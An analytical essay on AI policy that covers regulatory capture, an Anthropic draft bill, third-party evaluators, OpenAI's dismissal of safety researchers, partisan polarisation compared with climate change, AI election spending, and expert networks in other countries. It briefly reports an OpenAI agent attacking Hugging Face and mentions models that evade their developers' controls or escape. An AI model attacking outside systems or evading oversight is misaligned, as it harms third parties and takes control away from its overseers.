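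In *Leveraged Interests*, Pagliari and Young say they think scholars exaggerate the power of a few financial firms. They find that many private groups, inside and outside finance, take part in disputes over financial rules, and that banks' influence depends partly on whether they can tie their interests to those of other groups. An AI company would similarly have more influence with hospitals, start-ups and software firms on its side than alone.

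### What policy experts told Wei and colleagues

Most lobbying takes place in private, so Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with AI policy experts who see it. Most of the experts were in the United States, and they included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, think tank staff and grantmakers. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewees reviewed a list of possible channels of influence and said which mattered most in AI policy.

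| Channel | Interviews that named it | An example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 of 17 | Telling officials that rules would cost America its race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university research that needs the companies' computing power |
| Managing information | 9 | Publishing less about GPT-4 than about earlier models |
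| Status | 7 | Presenting "builders" as the only people who understand AI |
| Media capture | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles and events |

Most of the interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy, although many worried about how much influence the industry had. Most also feared weak rules, or none, more than strict rules that would shut out competitors. Only three discussed companies using policy against their rivals. One of them said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars, because the cost keeps rivals out anyway.

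A former congressional staffer described a tactic between these two. A large company may ask Congress to turn its existing practices into law, so that it changes very little while its competitors have to catch up. The staffer also said that companies like to argue about technical details, where they have better numbers than anyone else, but thought technical advice could be both useful and self-serving. At one hearing, the staffer said, experts from a cryptocurrency exchange had offered real knowledge "mixed in with things that fit the company's goals".

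These 17 interviews cannot measure the industry's influence. Wei and colleagues did not choose their interviewees at random, and they asked only about harmful influence. Showing interviewees a list probably led them to mention more channels than they would have unprompted. The interviewees also named 14 goals for AI regulation, from preventing harm to promoting innovation. If experts can't agree on what the public interest is, they will often disagree about whether a law goes against it.

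The counts are more useful when other records support them. In 2023, industry hired 85 per cent of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite. The total number of AI lobbyists there had more than doubled in a year.

### The study that counted 249 instances

In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked for similar tactics in the news. They listed 27 mechanisms, including lobbying, hype, retaliation against whistleblowers and disregard for existing laws, then found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles.

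The articles came from two very different samples. The researchers drew 25 of them from a collection they had built up in their own discussion forum, partly because the articles concerned capture. The other 75 were Reuters stories about AI regulation, from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025 that included AI summits and the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the forum articles but 3 per cent of the Reuters ones. The "revolving door", in which people move between government and industry, appeared in 24 per cent and 5 per cent respectively. Still, 64 of the 75 Reuters stories contained at least one mechanism.

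Two researchers coded each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They then discussed their differences and agreed on a final list. This is a reasonable way to catch mistakes, but another team could easily have reached a total far from 249.

Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how much capture occurs or whether any mechanism changed a policy, so under Wei and colleagues' definition, the 249 instances are possible causes of capture rather than cases of it. Some are only loosely related to capture. For example, a company that breaches copyright law is evading the rules, and would have less need to if it controlled them. The paper's conclusion that governments should treat capture as an emergency may be right, but the study did not collect the evidence about outcomes needed to support it.

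The researchers also recorded how companies and officials justified such behaviour. They found these arguments in 49 articles and sorted them into 11 groups, none of which was a warning that AI might kill people. The most common argument was that regulation stifles innovation, followed by complaints about red tape, appeals to the national interest and concerns about competitiveness.

### Anthropic's draft bill

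Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine each developer and its advanced models. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours.

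The thresholds are far lower than the Delphi study's definition of catastrophe, and they imply about $20 million per casualty, compared with $100,000 per death in the study. They resemble the thresholds in California's existing law, so Anthropic did not invent them to suit itself.

Using the power would be harder for the government. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) explains that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

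The draft would also override state laws on advanced AI in California, New York and Illinois but keep others, such as child safety laws. The FRONTIER Act that its sponsors introduced in July would have done much the same. Anthropic's version went further by preventing state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. It also gave the Commerce Department no power to set safety standards later, so only Congress could have strengthened the rules.

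We can read most of these provisions in two ways.

| Provision | Why an independent expert might want it | Why a company might want it |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking only for imminent risks | It stops officials from banning models on vague fears | Imminence is hard to prove before a model is released |
| Evaluators paid by developers | Testing can start without waiting for public money | Developers can look for a lenient evaluator |
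| A court order for every block | It protects developers from political punishment | It makes blocking slow and uncertain |
| Override of state laws | Developers follow a single national standard | Stricter state rules disappear |
| Duties on security, escaped models and automated AI research | They address serious dangers that FRONTIER handled less well | A company that already does this work gains on its rivals |

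The court order is the hardest provision to judge. The government had recently blocked Anthropic's own models with little apparent regard for its specialists' tests. A company in that position would want a judge to check the government's reasons, and so might anyone who cares about fair government. But fairness doesn't explain why the judge should have to consider only the harm from blocking a model, and that clause looks designed to protect the company. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic worried more about rules against itself than about whether the government could enforce rules against everyone.

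Comparing a company's requests with those of experts who would not profit from them can help separate expertise from self-interest. Anthropic and its critics both want outside evaluators and prompt reports of danger, which suggests that these requests reflect expertise. They disagree about the court's instructions, the missing standards and the limits on the states, and Anthropic's position on each would give it more freedom. If Congress adopted Anthropic's position on these points largely because the company had asked for it, and the resulting clauses later kept a dangerous model in use, that would be a clear case of capture.

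Nothing like that has happened so far. Anthropic told reporters that the draft contained proposals it had been promoting openly since June. After the criticism, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. None of the three serious bills circulating by December would override stronger state laws.

Calvin and several other critics of the draft belong to the AI risk network, and Hashim's article appeared in Transformer, whose main funder gets most of its money from an investor in Anthropic. If Anthropic controlled the network, its members would hardly have forced the company to retreat within days.

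### Who may check the companies

The July version of FRONTIER and Anthropic's draft both rely on outside evaluators. FRONTIER would have required evaluators to meet standards and obtain a licence, while Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI predicted that under self-certification, evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price.

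Anthropic's rule on payment would not prevent this, because an evaluator can receive the same fee whatever it finds and still know that the developer will choose someone else next year. Before the 2008 crisis, credit rating agencies had a similar relationship with the banks whose securities they rated. Licensing would exclude evaluators who lack the skills or do careless work, but licensed firms could still compete for the developers' business. A regulator could instead assign evaluators to developers and pay the evaluators from a fee that every developer owes.

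Deciding who would deserve a licence is harder. A rule against any past connection with AI companies would exclude many of the most skilled people, who learned to test advanced models there. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought that few credible leaders in AI policy had no ties to industry and would not seek a job there later. Another worried that auditors attend the same events as the people they audit. Evaluators who rely on philanthropy avoid depending on the companies but face the criticism about donors' influence instead.

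The government could also misuse licences, because whoever writes the conditions decides which experts officials will hear. An administration could refuse a licence to evaluators whose findings it disliked, or give one to a firm that a favoured company recommended. The White House has already removed one director of its testing centre, partly because he had worked at Anthropic.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* raises a broader objection to putting one government regulator in charge. AI companies could pressure the regulator, and so could professions that AI threatens, such as law and medicine. This concern is fair, but Wei and colleagues think companies can capture private evaluators in much the same ways as they capture government agencies.

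### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Even an honest evaluator depends on what a company's staff will tell it. On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. The researchers and the company disagree about the reason.

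In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies a week later, the researchers denied mishandling anything. Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, the evaluator it had brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026, Associated Press) reports that Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the letter, he was careful to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests" of the company.

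OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not explain publicly what the researchers had shared or how.

Outsiders cannot settle this without seeing the messages. A company that holds valuable secrets has to be able to dismiss people who leak them, including safety researchers. Both sides may be describing the same conduct, with Korbak telling METR things that he considered part of his job and OpenAI considered confidential. In that case, the dispute is about who decides what an evaluator may know, which at present is the company.

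The dismissals could affect evaluators whichever account is true. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) reports that the researchers wrote that former colleagues had become "afraid to speak and operate" as they used to. That is their impression, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff. Still, an employee who has seen three colleagues fired would probably consult a lawyer before answering more questions from METR.

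The arrangement did produce a detailed report on the Hugging Face attack, which METR published in late August. But OpenAI had chosen to invite METR in. A law that gave licensed evaluators the right to question staff, and protected staff who answered, would make such inquiries less dependent on a company's goodwill.

### Whether warnings of catastrophe serve the companies

Many critics suspect that AI companies encourage talk of extinction because they profit from it. Yew and Judge make this charge in the title of a 2025 paper, *Anti-Regulatory AI: How "AI Safety" is Leveraged Against Regulatory Oversight*, which *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) cites. Critics usually mean that warnings might keep out competitors by leading to new rules, advertise how powerful a product is, or draw officials' attention away from other harms. *Brainrot* (2026), for instance, argues that loss of skills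 to AI and addiction to it are overlooked risks, and that corporate initiatives influence which risks get priority.

The claim about competitors has little support. Few of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought it described the industry, and companies mostly lobby for fewer rules. Warnings of catastrophe are also missing from the arguments that Birhane and colleagues collected, where we would expect to find them if they were the companies' main tool. Their absence is only moderate evidence against the claim, because the researchers were looking for arguments that excuse capture and the articles they studied end in March 2025. But one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees described something similar, in which executives who oppose regulation promote engineers who supposedly understand AI too well to fear it.

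It is harder to rule out that companies use warnings as advertising. A company that says its next model could be dangerous also implies that the model will be powerful, and investors may notice the power more than the danger. Birhane and colleagues' list includes hype, and some warnings might be hype. But a warning can help a company's sales and still be true, so an official can learn little about the danger from the company's motive. Warnings can also hurt a company's business. The government's alarm about Mythos led to export controls on Anthropic's own models.

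The claim about distraction may be partly right, since officials have limited time. It is less convincing as an explanation of what companies want, because many of them have opposed rules on both catastrophic risk and present harms.

The evidence better fits a narrower claim, that companies can gain from general warnings about future AI, especially if they also write the remedy, but have much less to gain from specific findings about the models they sell now. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a sentence about extinction that committed them to nothing. Anthropic warned of grave dangers and then proposed a law under which its models would have been hard to block. If the narrower claim is right, companies should be least comfortable when an outsider with access to their systems reports a particular failure. OpenAI's dispute with its researchers might be an example, though if OpenAI's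 account is right, it was an ordinary case of staff breaking confidentiality.

Some company employees do not share their employers' interests. Jacob Coxon gave up his shares in Anthropic before he warned the public, and the three researchers kept criticising OpenAI after they lost their jobs there. An official who hears a warning from someone in the industry should ask what that person stands to gain or lose by giving it, and whether anyone outside the company has been able to check the warning.

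## Whether AI risk will divide parties as climate change did

A legislator who hears a warning may also ask which party it helps. American climate scientists have faced this problem for decades. After the 1990s they agreed more strongly that people are warming the planet, but Republican voters became less likely to accept it over the same years. If AI risk follows the same path, its experts could persuade most of their profession and still fail to persuade half of Congress.

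### How climate change became a party issue

Environmental protection once had support in both parties. Richard Nixon, a Republican, signed several of the most important American environmental laws. *Climate-Change Views*, Dunlap's 2008 analysis of Gallup polls, reports that until the mid-1990s Democratic voters were typically only about ten points more likely than Republicans to want more environmental spending. The parties started out even closer together on climate change.

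| Year | Republicans who say the effects of warming have begun | Democrats who say so | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 47% | 46% | 1 |
| 2008 | 41% | 76% | 35 |
| 2016 | 41% | 75% | 34 |
| 2026 | 28% | 82% | 54 |

The 2016 figures come from *The Political Divide on Climate Change* (Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh, 2016), which puts the 1997 figures slightly further apart, at 48 and 52 per cent. The latest figures come from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S*, which also reports a wider gap on the cause of warming. In 2001, 52 per cent of Republicans and 72 per cent of Democrats blamed human activity, compared with 28 and 90 per cent now. Pew words the question differently and finds a gap of 54 points, according to NCSE's *The latest Pew Research Center survey on climate change* (2026).

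Ignorance of what scientists think explains little of this. Between 1997 and 2008, the share of Republicans who said most scientists believed in global warming rose from 39 to 56 per cent, while the share who said the news exaggerated its seriousness rose from 34 to 59 per cent. Many Republicans had apparently heard about the scientists' agreement and discounted it.

Most explanations of the partisan divide over climate change start with party leaders. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) describes how voters who cannot judge the science rely on signals from the party they prefer, much as Haas's officials rely on experts' reputations. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, compared climate change with evolution, another subject on which many conservatives disagree with the scientific consensus.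 Conservatives' exposure to the news strongly predicted whether they doubted climate change but had no influence on whether they rejected evolution. That difference points to political argument in the news, rather than a general distrust of science, as the source of their doubts about climate change.

Scholars disagree about which party's leaders caused the partisan divide over climate change. Dunlap points to the Republican side. After the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 called for cuts in carbon dioxide, conservative commentators such as Rush Limbaugh attacked both the evidence and the cuts, and Republican leaders became sceptical too. Merkley and Stecula (2020) argue in *Party Cues in the News* that Democratic leaders caused a backlash by taking up climate change. Big Think reports that signals from Democratic leaders came first and Republican scepticism followed, while changes in opinion did not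 predict changes in the signals. Merkley and Stecula also ran an experiment in which nearly 3,000 adults read about the scientific consensus along with a statement from a politician of one party or the other, and the results supported the same conclusion.

An enthusiastic champion may hurt a cause. The best-known person warning about climate change was Al Gore, a former Democratic vice president, whose film came out in 2006 and who shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 2007. John McCain, the Republican candidate for president in 2008, had proposed laws to cut emissions, but he did not win over his party's voters. By 2010, after Barack Obama had taken office, only 29 per cent of Republicans said the effects of warming had begun.

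Industry also organised to spread doubt about climate science. Dunlap and colleagues describe an alliance of fossil fuel companies, the US Chamber of Commerce, conservative think tanks and media, and a small number of dissenting scientists, whom journalists quoted for balance. In 2009, when Democrats controlled both houses of Congress and hoped to pass a climate law, groups such as Americans for Prosperity turned the anger of the new Tea Party movement against it. Fossil fuel companies had much more at stake than DuPont had in the ozone talks. DuPont could sell a substitute for CFCs, but a strict climate law threatened every coal company's main business.

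Climate change would probably have divided the parties somewhat in any case, because they were moving apart on many subjects. Congress was already divided when AI became an issue there. AI risk would be following the same path as climate change if party leaders took opposite sides and their voters came to agree with them, if the industry funded mainly one party, if a proposed law threatened particular companies with heavy costs, or if nearly everyone giving the warnings came from one political side.

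### What divided state legislators

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied AI policy in American states between 2019 and 2022, when it was still mostly bipartisan. They surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states and followed the debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They identify four things that can trigger a party split: how supporters define the problem, which remedy they propose, who speaks for and against it, and which existing policy area the issue gets attached to.

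In the survey, 76 per cent of Democrats and 70 per cent of Republicans thought AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern. Two-thirds of legislators wanted to start regulating AI immediately. The parties disagreed much more about methods. Sixty-seven per cent of Democrats preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38 per cent of Republicans. Most Republicans wanted something looser. The parties also disagreed about uses of AI that touched on older disputes between them. Half of the Democrats thought the risks of police use outweighed the benefits, compared with only 18 per cent of Republicans.

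Only about 2 per cent of the legislators whom the researchers emailed took part in the survey, roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans. A survey this small could easily have missed a real difference of 15 points between the parties. The gaps on regulation and policing are large enough to be believable, but the findings of agreement are less certain.

The debates show how a partisan split can start or be avoided. In 2019 Idaho considered a bill on software that predicts whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. Supporters first argued that such software could be racially biased, and they met opposition. The Republican sponsor then dropped the requirement that the software be free of bias but kept the one that let the public inspect how it worked. The bill passed unanimously, with help from the bail industry, which loses business when courts use such software to release people without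 bail.

In Illinois, by contrast, bipartisan support weakened slightly. In 2019 legislators from both parties agreed that employers should tell applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess a video interview. Two years later, an amendment required some employers to report the race of the people they interviewed and hired. A small group of Republicans voted against it, even though it had no enforcement provisions.

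In Colorado, a 2021 bill on discrimination in insurance pricing set ten insurance associations against twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups, and passed on a party-line vote. No academics testified. The next year, six academics supported a bill to limit facial recognition in schools and policing, only two industry witnesses opposed it, and some Republicans voted for it. The academics may have helped, which would fit the view that experts can teach governments. But the first bill affected insurers, who are an old and well-organised lobby, while the second regulated public bodies, so the academics may have made little difference.

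Jacobson and colleagues use the term "subsystem shopping" for steering an issue towards a more favourable subsystem, which is a policy area, such as criminal justice, with its own established sides. They also warn that some of the early agreement was a "pseudo-consensus", in which Republicans could accept a mild rule because it headed off a stronger one, and Democrats could accept it as a first step towards one.

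None of the four laws dealt with catastrophic risk, but the findings suggest that loss of control should be easier to discuss across party lines than racial bias, because it is a new problem not associated with either party. The remedies would probably be more divisive, since requiring a licence to release a model, or letting the government block a release, is the kind of formal regulation on which the two parties' legislators already disagreed in 2021.

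### What voters think

Voters in both parties are worried about AI. In a late September 2026 survey of 2,140 adults by the polling centre AP-NORC, 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans said the technology was moving too quickly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten adults, with similar shares in both parties, said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control.

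The 22-point gap on speed is about as large as the 2001 gap on the cause of global warming. The comparison is rough, since one question is about a pace and the other about a fact, but it shows that the parties are starting out more divided on AI than they were on climate change in 1997, when they agreed almost perfectly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, Associated Press, 2026) also reports that, in AI policy, Republicans care more about economic growth and competition with countries such as China, while Democrats care more about harm to the environment.

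Neither party has a clear lead in public trust on AI yet. Twenty-three per cent of adults trust the Democrats more on the issue, 21 per cent trust the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trust neither. Only about half of people who identify with a party say their own side would handle AI better.

Many Republican voters have also not adopted their president's position. Trump has opposed slowing AI down and called the idea that it would destroy humanity a hoax, yet more than half of Republicans say it is developing too fast. They may have heard him and disagreed, or they may not have been paying attention. Republican opinion on climate change took about ten years to move, so one poll taken within weeks of the September panic is weak evidence that Republicans will continue to differ from Trump on AI.

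### What members of Congress say and sign

On November 19, 2026, House members from both parties announced an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which will bring in outside experts, brief colleagues after AI incidents and promote bipartisan bills. Its chairs are the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and the Republican Nathaniel Moran. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, considers it notable that seven of the 26 founding members are Republicans, given the White House's opposition to regulating AI.

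Having seven Republicans among the caucus's 26 members is notable, but that is only about a quarter, at a time when Republicans held most House seats. Joining a caucus also takes very little commitment, and Republicans are scarcer among those who have gone further and sponsored bills. Celeste Maloy is the only Republican among the main sponsors of the three serious bills on advanced AI. AIP's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) lists one Democratic cosponsor and no Republican ones for Josh Hawley's bill to create a federal evaluation programme.

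Two people have tried to track what every member of Congress says about AI. In January 2026 Zephaniah Roe published *What Washington Says About AGI*. Roe used one AI model to search for each member's statements and another to score them. The models found no substantial quotations from 151 members. Roe saw no party split in how seriously members took the prospect of human-level AI, but the members most worried about a threat to humanity were mostly Democrats.

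Roe's list of the 21 members who took advanced AI most seriously is more revealing than the scores. Ten are Republicans, and Roe describes five of them as concerned only about losing a race to China. Roe describes none of the Democrats this way. Members of both parties had noticed that AI might become very powerful, but they differed on what to fear. Haas would call this a difference of interpretation, and it could matter more than awareness, because someone who mainly fears losing a race has a reason to oppose anything that slows US AI development.

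The newer tracker, *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (Amram, 2026), gives each member a letter grade. It counts 42 senators and 120 representatives in the next Congress with an A or a B, meaning that they have made statements that take catastrophic risk seriously. The AI model Claude assigned the initial grades. The Senate count is more reliable because Amram checked nearly all the senators' grades, changing a few, but checked the House less thoroughly.

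These totals are much higher than Roe's scores would suggest. The trackers used different scales, so comparing them cannot show how many members changed their minds, though the summer's incidents probably persuaded some. The totals also don't show whether the concern crosses party lines, because nearly all 42 senators could belong to one party. Both trackers grade members on what they say, so a senator can earn an A for a speech and then vote against every bill.

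Outside Congress, a coalition of twenty organisations wrote to Senate leaders on September 16, 2026. The letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), asked for binding government safety standards, compulsory independent audits, and a federal law that lets states go further. The signatories included parts of the AI risk network, such as the Future of Life Institute, and groups better known for consumer protection or children's safety, such as Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media. All twenty endorsed the statement that advanced AI poses "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". The support of groups concerned with present harms matters because critics have long said that such warnings distract from those harms.

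The coalition's members work on a wide range of subjects but are less varied politically. At least one signatory, the Institute for Family Studies, is conservative. Several others, such as Public Citizen and Demand Progress Action, usually work with Democrats, and one of the five individual signatories, Alex Bores, had just run for Congress as a Democrat. The letter's requests may be sensible, but a Republican senator reading the list of signatories would find few familiar allies. If Merkley and Stecula's findings apply to AI, adding more names from the left would help little and might do harm.

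### Where the election money went

Companies and their investors spent heavily on the 2026 midterm elections through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 seats. There were two main networks of AI super PACs.

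| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Main backers | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Significant backing from Anthropic; its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million |
| Arms | One for each party | One for each party |

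*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own donations went to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on the condition that it not spend the money on elections.

The most expensive fight took place within one party, when Bores, a New York assemblyman who had co-written the state's AI safety law, ran in a Democratic primary for the House. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. (Sledge puts their combined spending slightly lower, at $21.3 million.) Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry's spending did not produce a nominee opposed to regulation.

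The networks then became more cautious. Just before the election, Sledge calculated that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to general election races that either side could win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes a similar practice among the cryptocurrency industry's super PACs, which spend fairly small sums supporting candidates who would win anyway and then advertise their success rate. Most of the money the two industries spent on competitive races supported candidates who lost. The AI networks' largest expenditure of that kind was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline".

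So far, AI political spending looks different from the fossil fuel industry's campaign. AI money goes to both sides of the argument about regulation, and each side supports candidates from both parties. As long as that continues, Republicans who favour safety rules and Democrats who oppose them can both hope for a super PAC's support.

The 2026 midterm results could make AI risk a more partisan issue. Democrats won control of Congress, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, attributes part of their success to voters' anger about data centres. That anger seems to cross party lines, since voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. But Democratic candidates gained from it, and most Republicans backed by either AI network in the closest races lost. Democrats may conclude that attacking AI wins seats. Such attacks would also tie AI to the environment,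 the subject on which the parties are already furthest apart. Republicans who might have listened to warnings about losing control of AI could then see them as part of a Democratic campaign against data centres.

### Britain

British politicians have largely kept AI risk out of party conflict. A Conservative government founded the AI Security Institute and a Labour government kept it. ControlAI's supporters in Parliament come from several parties.

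This may reflect British politics more than anything about AI. The campaign for a British climate law won the signatures of 412 MPs, more than any single party then had, around the time American opinion on climate was splitting. Tesler's comparison of countries supports this reading. He finds that public doubt about climate change depends heavily on how often people hear politicians argue about it, and British voters have rarely heard party leaders argue about AI catastrophe.

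Britain's parties have also had little to argue about. No British government has introduced a bill that would stop a company from releasing an AI model, so the parties have not yet had to agree on anything expensive.

### Agreement or lack of attention

Survey evidence suggests that the early lack of party division over AI risk came at least partly from a lack of interest, since people who have not thought much about a subject have little reason to divide over it. In June 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, including the United States and Britain, and found that they ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. In a separate test of campaign messages on 1,063 people, messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst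 in every demographic group.

Attention has since grown. The House caucus cites midterm polling in which more than half of voters called AI a major issue. If inattention alone had kept the parties from dividing, they should now be moving apart, and there are some signs of this. Jacobson and colleagues cite 2025 research that found growing party divides over AI governance, and the gap on speed is now substantial. But the polls asked different questions at different times, so they cannot show how much the gap has grown. Most of the new attention seems to go to data centres and jobs, and catastrophic risk may still be a minor concern for most voters.

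The remaining agreement is real, but nearly everyone can support keeping AI under human control when the question includes no tradeoff. Republicans and Democrats also agreed about global warming in 1997, before most of them had heard what a treaty would require. They would probably divide much more over whether the government should block a popular American model while a Chinese rival stays on sale, because that question sets the control both parties want against the competition Republicans care more about.

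Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to talk less about extinction and more about everyday harms, which would attract more attention. The polling suggests that a campaign about jobs need not divide Republicans and Democrats, who put similar weight on protecting workers, but that one about the water and electricity data centres use probably would.

AI risk still has some advantages over climate change in avoiding a partisan divide. The AI industry is split, neither party has claimed the issue, and a few Republicans, including Hawley and Moran, have taken it up early. The dangers of AI may also become visible sooner, as they did when OpenAI's agent attacked Hugging Face. But visible evidence does not guarantee that the parties will agree. The planet has kept warming since 2008, yet fewer Republicans now say that the effects have begun.

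A party split therefore looks fairly likely but avoidable. The risk is high in 2027, when Democratic leaders will control which bills reach a vote and a Republican president who has mocked the warnings will decide whether to sign them. If most Republicans vote against the first bill that imposes real costs, their voters will get a clear signal of where their party stands on AI, as they did on climate change after Kyoto. That signal would be much less clear if a Republican were among the bill's lead sponsors and enough Republicans voted for it to make a veto embarrassing for the president.

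## What happens in countries with few experts in the network

The people who test advanced AI models and study how they might go wrong live mostly in a few countries, and a minister in Zambia or Bolivia has probably never met one. American legislators who doubt a warning about AI can ask another expert, but officials in most countries have hardly any local experts to ask.

On the teaching view, having few experts need not matter much, because experts elsewhere can persuade one powerful government, which then brings others along, as the United States did with ozone. But the other governments still have to understand what they are agreeing to, and they may refuse to follow. Both problems have arisen before, over sea pollution, AIDS and climate change.

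### Ecologists in Mediterranean governments

In 1975 the governments around the Mediterranean adopted an action plan against pollution, with help from the United Nations Environment Programme, and in 1980 they agreed a treaty on pollution from land. The poorer governments had reason to hold back, because they were trying to industrialise and treating waste would cost money they wanted for factories.

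*Do regimes matter?* (Haas, 1989) examines why countries complied with the plan. Haas found that the plan gave more power to a group of experts on the sea and its ecology, who cooperated across borders and led their own governments to adopt new aims. Algeria's leaders had treated pollution control as a threat to development, but they came to support the plan after such experts gained posts in the administration. Egypt's position changed in the same way. Policy changed less in countries where these experts had little authority.

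A realist would point out that a government already committed to cleaning up its coast will also hire ecologists, so the appointments may be a result of the new policy rather than its cause. This explanation is less plausible for Algeria, which was hostile at first. If Haas is right, a specialist in the ministry may do more for a country than a seat at an international meeting.

### AIDS policy in South Africa

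South Africa had good medical scientists, but its government rejected their advice. In 1999 President Thabo Mbeki said that AZT, a drug that helps prevent mothers from passing HIV to their babies, was toxic and that the government would not provide it. He then questioned whether HIV causes AIDS at all. In 2000 he set up an advisory panel with equal numbers of mainstream scientists and dissidents, which made a tiny minority look like half the field. His health minister, Manto Tshabalala-Msimang, recommended garlic, lemon juice and olive oil as treatments.

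Jeremy Youde (2016), in *AIDS, South Africa, and the Politics of Knowledge*, calls the dissidents a "counter-epistemic community", meaning a group of experts whose account of cause and effect contradicted the mainstream one. He first set out the idea in *The Development of a Counter-Epistemic Community* (2005). Youde gives two reasons why the government listened to them. Earlier South African governments had used public health to justify racist laws, so some of the new leaders suspected that foreign health campaigns were another attempt at control. Mbeki had also committed the country to an "African Renaissance", in which Africans would find their own solutions to African problems. With the dissidents' help, he could reject Western advice and still claim scientific support, although Youde notes that nearly all the dissidents came from Western countries too.

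Youde thinks the case exposes a gap in Haas's theory, which assumes that only one epistemic community forms on any issue. Haas allowed for members who disagree about policy, but he did not say what happens when two groups disagree about the cause of the problem. Many of the AIDS dissidents had advanced degrees and important university posts, so an official who judged experts by their credentials could not easily have told the two groups apart.

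In *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa*, Chigwedere, Seage and colleagues (2008) attributed about 334,000 AIDS deaths between 2000 and 2005 to government policy. They compared the share of AIDS patients who got treatment each year with the share the government could reasonably have treated. In 2005, about 320,000 people died of AIDS. Twenty-three per cent of patients were getting treatment, and the researchers thought 50 per cent could have been, so they attributed 27 per cent of that year's deaths, or 86,400, to government policy. They also estimated that 35,000 babies were born with HIV because the government did not give their mothers a cheap and simple drug.

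These figures depend heavily on how many patients the government could have treated. If it could have treated at most 40 per cent by 2005, the number of deaths falls to about 227,000. If it could have treated 70 per cent, roughly what Namibia managed, the number rises to about 503,000. According to AIDSTruth, the economist Nicoli Nattrass used the Western Cape, a province that defied national policy, as her standard and reached a similar total, estimating that 343,000 deaths between 1999 and 2007 were preventable.

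Gow (2009), in *The adequacy of policy responses to the treatment needs of South Africans*, blames a weak public health system as well as denial. The government adopted a national treatment plan in November 2003, but the provinces could not hire enough health workers, and $313 million of the planned budget went unspent. But a lack of money or staff cannot explain why the government restricted a drug it had been offered free. Botswana, a neighbour with similar resources per person, was treating 85 per cent of its patients by 2005.

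The pressure that produced the 2003 plan came largely from South Africans, led by the Treatment Action Campaign. Mbeki's government could not so easily dismiss them as outsiders.

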